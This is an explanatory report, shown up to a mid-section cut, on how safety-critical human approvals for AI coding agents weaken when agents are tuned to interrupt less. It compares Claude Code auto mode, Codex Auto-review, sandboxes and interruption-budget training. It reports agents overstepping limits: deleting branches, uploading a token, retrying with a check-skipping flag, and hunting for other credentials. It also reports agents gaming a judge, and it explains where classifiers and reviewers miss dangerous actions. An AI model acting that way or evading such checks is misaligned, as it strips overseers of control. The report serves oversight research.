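# Protecting safety-critical human approvals when AI agents are optimised to interrupt less

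## What an approval does and how it can be weakened

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans its next step, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, and a developer can add a checkpoint there that requires a person's approval before an action is carried out.

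An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person, or a system standing in for one, allows the proposed action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found approval gates in 15.

Most actions that reach these gates are routine, such as running a test or installing a package, but a few could do serious harm. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log of agents that overstepped, kept by Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel lines of work) from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. A safety-critical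 approval is one for an action like these, whose harm would be severe or hard to reverse. Developers and users want agents to ask less often, and safety-critical approvals sit in the same queue as the routine requests they want to remove.

### From proposed command to decision

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, follows a customer-support agent through one request. A user types "Cancel order 123," and the model responds with a call to the cancel_order tool for that order. The developer has marked the tool as needing approval, so the harness doesn't run it. The harness records an interruption and returns a list of pending requests with a saved copy of the run. The developer's application then collects a decision, which can come minutes or days later. If the request is approved, the same run resumes from the saved copy and the tool cancels the order. If it is refused,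 OpenAI explains elsewhere in its documentation, the model receives a message in place of the tool's result and continues.

The gate guarantees a pause, but not that anyone thinks about the request. The sample code in OpenAI's guide prints "Approval required" and then approves every pending request in a loop, with no person involved. A careless developer could ship that sample and truthfully report that every cancellation had passed through an approval step.

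A refusal blocks only one action and leaves the agent's goal in place. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. That path may be safer, or it may be worse, as in one case from Anthropic's log where a deployment command failed an automatic check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

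Many actions never reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a typical order of evaluation in which some rules first block forbidden actions, others then let low-risk actions proceed, and whatever remains goes to a human. In Claude Code, the harness applies these rules, not the model. According to Anthropic's documentation for the product, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but not what the software allows.

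### What an agent may ask and what it must ask

An interruption is any request from an agent that demands a person's attention during a task. Some interruptions are discretionary questions, which the agent chooses to ask without a rule requiring it, such as which of two libraries the user would prefer. Others are mandatory confirmations, which are requests for approval that a rule requires regardless of the agent's judgement.

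Claude Code handles clarifying questions and approvals separately. In its auto mode, a classifier (a second model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked) reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, this mode also nudges the agent to keep working without clarifying questions, yet any "ask" rule the user has written still forces a prompt. Developers seem to want the agent to stop for both reasons. Of the 203 users of coding agents surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. A count of interruptions combines the two, so a team that watches only the total can't tell whether its agent is asking fewer questions about libraries or no longer seeking approval to change the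 live database.

Failures of approval also need two separate measures. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals put to a reviewer that the reviewer rejects. The missed-request rate is the share of actions needing human approval that run without a request for it. Write *c* for the catch rate and *m* for the missed-request rate, and suppose that every dangerous action needs approval. The share of dangerous actions that human review stops is then

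(1 − *m*) × *c*.

If half of an agent's dangerous actions go ahead without a request for approval, a reviewer who catches 80% of the rest stops 40% of the total. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only 50%. A seeded test places a known harmful item among the real requests to see whether the reviewer notices it. This measures only her catch rate, *c*, and can't detect dangerous actions that the agent took without asking.

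### Why fewer interruptions became a goal

Complaints about approval prompts are understandable. Wang and colleagues describe a developer asking Claude Code to reorganise an application's log-in code. That one task can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file written and each command run. Each prompt interrupts the developer's other work, and the agent sits idle until the developer answers. At half a minute per decision, a hundred requests take fifty minutes of someone's time, and an organisation that employs people to answer them pays for that time.

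Reviewing is tiring as well as slow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding.

Vendors have a clear commercial incentive to interrupt users less. A user who must approve every file and command cannot start a large task and walk away, which is the reason Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives for offering an alternative. The problem grows with the length of the task. Nuro, a customer Anthropic names, runs research agents overnight for engineers to review in the morning, and a single unanswered prompt at one o'clock would stall the work until then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25%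 more pull requests (packaged changes to a codebase). This is the vendor's own comparison, not an experiment, and keen users may both adopt new settings and write more code.

There are safety reasons as well as commercial ones for agents to interrupt people less. People who answer too many pointless questions may stop reading the important ones, so cutting the pointless ones could improve oversight, provided the important ones are kept.

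### Three routes to a weaker approval

**The reviewer stops reading.** Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as requests accumulate. It ends in rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote. More worryingly, respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers at large. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of rubber-stamping,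 because most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

A bad approval isn't always the reviewer's fault, because careful reading does little to help when the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds this problem in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

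**A setting or a product change removes the approval step.** The most common way is an "always allow" button, which approves the current action and all later ones of its type. Wang and colleagues point out that each click expands what the agent may do without asking, and that users rarely narrow those permissions again. Other users turn prompts off altogether, a setting that some products call YOLO mode. Automatic approval appeared in 80 of the 290 reports. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice means nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

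Vendors also change gates. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The manual prompt now makes switching easier because it can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The option is left out when an "ask" rule forces the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt. Auto mode still has a gate by the definition above, but a classifier makes the decision instead of a person. Whether this makes approval weaker or stronger depends on whether the classifier's mistakes are worse than the person's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

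**The agent learns not to ask, or to ask in ways that are easy to approve.** Developers train models partly on signals from users, and an approval looks like a sign of success. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how this could weaken oversight without any developer intending it. A tired overseer quickly accepts a fluent explanation that would have made an alert one hesitate. If training counts a tired overseer's approval as equal to an alert one's, it favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this mechanism but do not measure it, so it remains a plausible worry. A simpler version of the worry is that penalising every question may suppress necessary questions along with idle ones.

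Training most directly affects discretionary questions, because the agent chooses whether to ask them. It cannot remove a mandatory confirmation that the harness enforces, but it can affect one indirectly by changing how the agent words the request or by steering the agent towards actions that no rule covers. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and, where it could have asked for permission, began searching the machine's files and settings for other access tokens. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, and nothing suggests that a penalty on asking caused it. The case does show that an agent that skips a question can appear from outside to be getting on with the job.

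An inattentive reviewer lowers the catch rate, and removing a gate raises the missed-request rate. A badly trained agent can have either effect.

### One hundred requests

Suppose an agent makes 100 approval requests in a week, 95 for routine actions and 5 for dangerous ones. Its developers build two new versions to reduce interruptions. Version A drops 90 of the routine requests, while version B drops 85 of them and all 5 requests for dangerous actions. Both versions carry out the actions without approval when they drop the requests. Suppose also that the reviewer approves every routine action and refuses every dangerous one.

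| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests shown to the reviewer | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reduction in interruptions | – | 90% | 90% |
| Missed-request rate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of requests approved | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Dangerous actions that run | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both versions reduce interruptions by 90%. So would an agent that dropped 90 requests at random, but on average it would run 4.5 of the 5 dangerous actions without asking. A 90% reduction in interruptions is therefore compatible with any missed-request rate from zero to 100%.

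The approvals row is misleading. Version A's users refuse half of what they see, while Version B's users never refuse anything, which a product team might read as satisfaction. A team that chose the version with fewer interruptions and refusals would pick B, even though B never gives its reviewer, however good, a chance to stop anything.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. If nobody is optimising for the interruption count, a fall in it may well mean that the agent understands its task better. Once developers select versions by the count, they also reward every other way of lowering it, and the easiest is for the agent not to ask. A low count doesn't by itself prove that the agent is failing to ask when it should. Claude Code has a mode that denies every action that would otherwise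 prompt the user, which brings permission prompts to zero with no missed requests but leaves work unfinished.

The natural remedy is to report the missed-request rate beside the interruption count, but the missed-request rate is much harder to measure. Software logs every prompt automatically. A request that was never made leaves no entry, so someone has to review the actions that ran and judge which of them the agent should have asked about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions at all.

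People who accept all of this still hold four main views on what to do. One is that an automated reviewer should take over routine approvals because, unlike people, it doesn't tire. Another would cap the number of discretionary questions an agent may ask in one task, so that it saves them for what matters. A third, held by Mitchell and colleagues, is that the reviewer's job is badly designed, and that better prompts, workloads and training could make human scrutiny work. The fourth is that safety-critical approvals should be fixed requirements that can't be traded for speed or convenience.

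## The case for automated review of routine actions

Supporters of automated review argue that people respond to frequent prompts in ways that make them less safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turning restrictions off or writing overly broad permission rules, as Anthropic found Claude Code users doing. Those who keep answering the prompts may approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise or are tired. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the checks off.

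The fair comparison for an automated reviewer is therefore the ordinary user, who may have turned the prompts off. When Anthropic showed paid testers a planted dangerous command, 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A classifier applies the same criteria to the two-hundredth command as to the first. It also requires no attention from the user, so she has less reason to switch it off.

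Trębacz and colleagues also argue for separating the reviewer from the working agent. Developers optimise the working agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure for it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run, and its developers can test and improve that decision separately.

In responses to a 2026 consultation by the US standards agency NIST, Perplexity and Anthropic also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, which is more cautious than full automation.

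### How auto mode reaches a decision

In auto mode, Claude Code runs many actions without sending them to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the harness first allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, along with actions covered by narrow permissions the user has already granted. It then allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control (software that records changes to files). The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

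In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In auto mode, that deletion would go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, the second stage receives the same input and reasons before deciding. The classifier should block this deletion, because the user never said which job she meant and the one the agent chose might belong to a colleague.

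The second stage is meant to reduce pointless blocks. It runs only on what the first stage flags, so it can release a harmless action but can't catch a dangerous one that the first stage missed. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the organisation, disabling logs and running production deployments. These are followed by a few exceptions and a test of whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic made that test strict. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The classifier must also judge commands by what they would do rather than how they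 look, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier. This addresses Mitchell and colleagues' worry that fluent explanations would win over tired human reviewers. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, such as the text of web pages, because they can carry hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping when Anthropic left both explanations and tool outputs in. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

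The choice limits what the classifier can check. If the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. It probably can't read a script that was already in the project either, because the agent would receive the contents as tool output. A command such as "python3 setup.py" may therefore be as uninformative to the classifier as it is to a human reviewer.

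The session continues after a block. The agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, the process stops instead.

Retries matter because wrong blocks accumulate over a long session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 26 harmless actions would carry about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial, and she presents this as evidence that the classifier is working. However, wrong blocks alone could produce a figure of that size.

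The limits of three and twenty also apply only to blocked actions, so a disastrous action that the classifier allows does not count toward either.

### Hard denies and broad permissions

A clear request from the user can override an ordinary block but not a hard deny. Anthropic applies a hard deny to sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denies. A hard deny works only when the classifier recognises that an action is of a forbidden kind.

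Anthropic tells administrators to use a deny rule in centrally managed settings for actions that must never run. The harness applies this rule before it runs the classifier, and the classifier's configuration cannot override it. Deny rules apply even in the mode that turns off permission prompts.

When a session enters auto mode, it suspends the user's broadest allow rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. A rule that lets any Python program run is one example. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of risky rules will be incomplete. Still, auto mode can be stricter than manual mode for a user who has granted a blanket permission. That permission returns when the user switches to another mode.

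### From option to default

Anthropic launched auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview on its Team plan, and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. It became the default on August 14, except for users who had pinned another setting. Enterprise customers and customers using Claude through a cloud provider still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would bring auto mode to other Claude apps, starting the following week with the Pro, Max and Team plans.

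Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its Claude apps contain no entry on auto mode up to November 6. This omission neither confirms the October rollout nor suggests that it was reversed, because the notes also leave out the changes made in March, July and August.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode changed over those months. In its first engineering account, Anthropic recommended the mode to people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. By August, Anthropic was comparing the mode with the average user clicking through prompts. Both claims can be true, but a default also applies to the careful minority, who may accept it without knowing that the mode was first recommended for other people.

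Anthropic supported the new default partly with evidence from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The model found such harm, at least as serious as damage to a production system, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weak evidence for auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor matters, the share with serious harm would fall without any gain in safety.

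### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a program can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. Codex works without review inside those limits but must request approval to cross them. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

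Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to 3, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports. A reviewer that approved everything would have cut interruptions to zero, so evidence of safety has to come from separate tests. In those tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of an agent overstepping.

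| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those outside the safe-tool list, narrow allow rules and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
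| At the limit | Manual approval returns | The turn ends |
| Status | Default on individual and team plans since August 2026 | Optional, with the user as default reviewer in May 2026 |

The two companies disagree about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore establish where "job abc123" came from, but the agent's account of its work might sway it. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. Anthropic found that extra material made its own classifier's decisions worse, but this may not hold for a reviewer built differently.

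When the reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the user can approve it for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with her approval attached, and the reviewer can refuse again if policy bars users from authorising that kind of action. Auto-review does not handle requests to operate another application on the user's computer, which still go directly to her.

Recent releases of Codex have made prompts easier to avoid. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a practitioner's account of an August release, describes a new command-line option that hands approvals to Auto-review. His *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that on August 20 OpenAI retired a policy under which Codex prompted users about every command that changed anything, even those the sandbox already restricted. Most of those prompts were probably redundant, but security teams had used them as a second check.

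### Confinement and undo

An automated reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so its supporters pair it with limits that don't depend on its judgement. An agent in a sandbox without network access can't send a secret anywhere, however persuasive its request. Good limits also reduce the number of requests. If too many mundane actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the limits, for instance by allowing one scratch folder or one exact test command, before teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

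*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports that show where confinement falls short. They come from software issue trackers, social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database, and cover February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. In 42% the harm reached beyond the project folder. People are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, so these percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

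Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the reports. Some blocked legitimate builds and tests, and the harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to disable the sandbox entirely, so a poorly suited sandbox can bring back the fatigue it was supposed to relieve. Even in a working sandbox, the agent can delete anything it has write access to.

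Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without review because, Anthropic reasons, version control makes those edits reviewable. But version control tracks only the files a user has selected, and users often exclude the sensitive ones. The reports include agents that overwrote credential files and discarded uncommitted work inside projects where they were allowed to act freely. Auto mode does send shell commands to the classifier, which now receives information about uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, but direct edits to untracked files remain a weakness.

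Researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes more of an agent's actions reversible by holding its changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo the changes if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes once. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

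YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with no loss of success. Codex, with its sandbox, also averaged 0.4.

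The damaging tasks were only 10 to 41 lines of code each, and the researchers were testing their own system. In the three cases that the agent misjudged, safety depended on a person reading the final review properly. Undo therefore replaces many small approvals with one larger one. This may suit human attention better, but the reviewer still has to read carefully. Undo also works only on files, so it can't reverse a sent payment or a change to a remote database.

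### Where the default leaves high-stakes actions

The main objection to auto mode is that, by default, it doesn't guarantee the human review that Anthropic recommends for high-stakes production changes. The default rules block production deployments unless the user's request authorised them, and the classifier decides whether it did. If the classifier finds authorisation, the deployment runs without a prompt; otherwise, the agent may try another route or ask the user.

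An "ask" rule is the one sure way to get a prompt. The harness applies it before the classifier runs, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. But the user has to anticipate the need for it, and a rule that names a command may not apply when a script makes the same change. In 52 of the 290 file-damage reports, filters failed because they checked a command's text and not its effect.

The classifier's typical mistake makes this gap more serious. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not mean to let the agent overwrite the code's history. One question to the user would usually settle this. OpenAI's Codex has a similar gap, because its reviewer can approve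 even high-risk actions if it finds enough authorisation from the user.

Defenders of the default can reply that prompting a user doesn't ensure a review, and that a tired user would approve many of these actions anyway. They can also point to customers who add their own protections. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands outright. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These examples show that experienced engineers can combine automated review with human approval. They are weak evidence about users who never open the settings, and Anthropic chose them for a promotional article.

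Switching to manual mode can also backfire because it restores blanket permissions. Suppose an engineer once allowed all Python programs and now leaves auto mode to supervise a production change. If a Python script makes that change, she will see no prompt, whereas auto mode would have sent the command to the classifier. Anthropic's advice to review such changes by hand works only if users first remove their broad rules.

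Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI security, agreed in a blog post of August 8, 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. These included the result of an evaluation Anthropic had commissioned, in which none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against auto mode. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

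Anthropic responds to the 11% figure by arguing that an imperfect classifier can still be valuable, since many users would otherwise have no guardrail. That is a good reason to prefer auto mode to no checks, but a weak reason to leave a person out of the few decisions that could be disastrous. Limiting access, as Willison prefers, fits well with automated review, but it can't help when the task requires access to production. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues are similarly cautious about the company's own Auto-review. They warn that it guarantees nothing, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

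Automated review can avoid this gap by sending sensitive actions to a person. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built his own version, in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total. It sent any action it marked as sensitive to a person through Slack, and the action waited for that person's decision. Zhou shelved the system when auto mode arrived. Auto mode first returns a blocked action to the agent, which can try something else.

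## The case for limiting how often an agent may ask

Automated review changes who decides on an agent's requests for approval, but it does less about the questions the agent chooses to ask, which also take up the user's time. Supporters of a limit argue that the user's attention is scarce, so an agent should look up whatever it can and ask only about what she alone knows, such as whether she prefers a refund or a replacement. A limit might also leave her more alert for the approvals that matter.

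### Weighing a question against its cost

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, put the argument into mathematical form in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings it found there. LookOut couldn't know whether she wanted a given meeting in her calendar, so it estimated a probability *p* that she did. The expected utility of going ahead is then

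*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted),

where *u* is how good or bad each outcome is for the user. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same shape, and the values for asking include the nuisance of the interruption.

Comparing the three options gives two thresholds for *p*. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the higher one. The thresholds depend on the stakes. A meeting scheduled by mistake takes a few clicks to remove, so a program that is 80% sure might reasonably go ahead. If a mistake would destroy the only copy of a database, even 99% may not be enough. Horvitz's account therefore sets no maximum number of questions, and an agent that has already asked nine should ask a tenth if enough depends on the answer.

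In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of learning an answer before making a decision. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for language models to estimate this value, which it adapts from work by Dong and colleagues. The model lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs and gives each a probability. It then drafts up to four questions and predicts the replies. It asks the best question only if it expects the reply to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than a fixed amount.

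The method didn't reduce the burden on users. For the questions it let through, the model's estimates of their value didn't correlate with a separate judge's ratings. Zhang and colleagues caution that this reflects on their adaptation, not on the original method. The method also has a safety problem that better estimates wouldn't fix. It measures how unsure the agent is about the user's wishes but ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do. An agent equally unsure about the colour of a shirt and the deletion of a database would give both questions the same score, whereas Horvitz's utilities would distinguish them.

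### Training an agent to ask well

An agent can also learn from experience which questions are worth asking. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Their method, PPP (productive, proactive and personalised), uses one language model to rewrite a precise task as a vague request and another to play the user, who knows the precise version and can supply the missing details if the agent asks.

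Each time the simulated user replies, it also classifies the effort that the question demanded.

| Effort | When it applies | Effect on the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The precise version of the task contains the answer | +0.05 for the session if every question is of this kind |
| Medium | The user can't or won't answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user has to find information beyond the task, for instance by reading documentation | −0.5 per question |

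The total reward adds these amounts to a score for completing the task and a score for respecting the user's preferences. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 preferences and used 12 of them in training. One simulated user wants at least three questions, another wants very short ones, and another wants none. The agent loses a full point if it asks that last user anything. If complete success is worth 1, an agent that asks this user one easy question and then solves the task perfectly gets a total reward of at most 0.05.

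Even with these penalties, the agent asked more often when requests were vague. On a task of finding which parts of a program needed changing, it went from asking at least one question on 50% of vague requests to doing so on 100%, while still asking little when requests were precise. Its accuracy on the vague requests rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. Averaged over all measures of task success and interaction, the trained model scored 62.0, compared with 45.3 before training and 40.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5. When Sun and colleagues removed the effort terms, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or had to work to answer.

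Almost nothing could go badly wrong in these tasks. During training, the software agent could read files but not change them, and the research agent could only search and open documents. The agent made real edits only in a later test, inside an isolated environment. None of the tasks required permission for a dangerous action, so we can't tell from the results whether the agent would still ask for it.

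The effort classes give some reason for concern. Suppose an agent asks, "Is this snapshot the only backup?" If the user has to check, the question counts as high-effort and the agent loses 0.5. If she says she doesn't know, the agent loses 0.1 for what Sun and colleagues regard as an unnecessary or badly posed question. Yet "yes" and "I don't know" would both be strong reasons not to delete the snapshot. In their discussion of ethics, they call human oversight essential and warn that too much emphasis on efficiency could reduce users' control, but their reward has no term for oversight.

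In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) first tried a flat penalty on every action that involved the user. This reduced the burden on the user but made the agent worse at its tasks because it explored less. They then set the penalty to zero and developed a different method, BAO. It first trains the agent on examples in which a stronger model keeps track of what it has learned, revises wrong guesses and plans its remaining turns. Reinforcement learning then penalises the agent for turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between.

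In a puzzle about working out a hidden mathematical function, 21% of actions involved the user under BAO, compared with 38% under UserRL, an earlier training method, and the score rose from 0.53 to 0.69. "Involving the user" here means submitting an answer for her to check. Yao and colleagues counted clarifying questions as actions on the environment and didn't penalise them. Their experiments, all on puzzle games, show that an agent can learn to do the necessary work before asking someone to check its answer, which is different from learning when it needs permission. The penalty could backfire if a developer applied it to approvals, because an agent about to take two dangerous steps in succession should ask twice in a row.

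Yao and colleagues also found that agents could learn to fool the simulated user. In a puzzle where agents had to work out a story's hidden twist, those trained with UserRL wrote long answers that confused the language model judging them, which then awarded undeserved points or gave away the solution. BAO reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Although the agents fooled a model rather than a person, the behaviour resembles what Mitchell and colleagues fear for tired human overseers.

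PPP directly penalises an agent for asking too little only when the simulated user wants at least three questions, whether or not the task needs them. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) bases the penalty on whether the query is ambiguous. Its agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear query. A separate reward measures the value of the information after the user replies, by how much the reply raised the probability that a fixed model assigns to the correct answer.

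The resulting agent asked about 87% of ambiguous queries on financial tables and 26% of clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it asked about none. Of the three training methods, this is the most promising for safety because it penalises the agent for not asking when it should have. It works because the dataset labels each query as ambiguous or clear. To train an agent to seek approval this way, someone would have to label which actions need it. Even with perfect labels, Li and colleagues' agent failed to ask in 13% of the cases where it should have.

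### Putting a number on attention

Zhang and colleagues give an agent an interruption budget, a cap on the number of discretionary questions it may ask in one task. They enforce the cap through the harness rather than relying on training. In their tests, just telling agents to ask sparingly saved only 16% of users' attention.

They also argue that counting questions is too crude. One agent might ask a customer to confirm the only order she has, while another proposes a replacement that only she can approve. Each has asked once, but the first wasted her time. The charge for each question is therefore

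1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10),

where *r* is a readability score from 0 to 20 and *v* is a value score from 0 to 10. The attention cost of a task is the sum of these charges. A perfectly clear and useful question costs 1 unit, and an unreadable, pointless one costs 3. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1.4.

A language model assigns both scores before seeing the user's reply. It gives a high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The criteria don't include the harm a wrong guess could do.

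The formula measures annoyance reasonably well. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and in 75% of the answers that expressed a preference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. The value score accounted for nearly all of that agreement. Readability had no clear effect by itself, although the paired conversations differed little in it. But the annotators were reading transcripts, and people who had to answer the questions might judge them differently.

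### What a small budget gives up

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline, a telecoms company and an online shop. A language model played the customer and gave the customer's preferences only when asked. Without a cap, agents asked an average of 2.8 discretionary questions per session.

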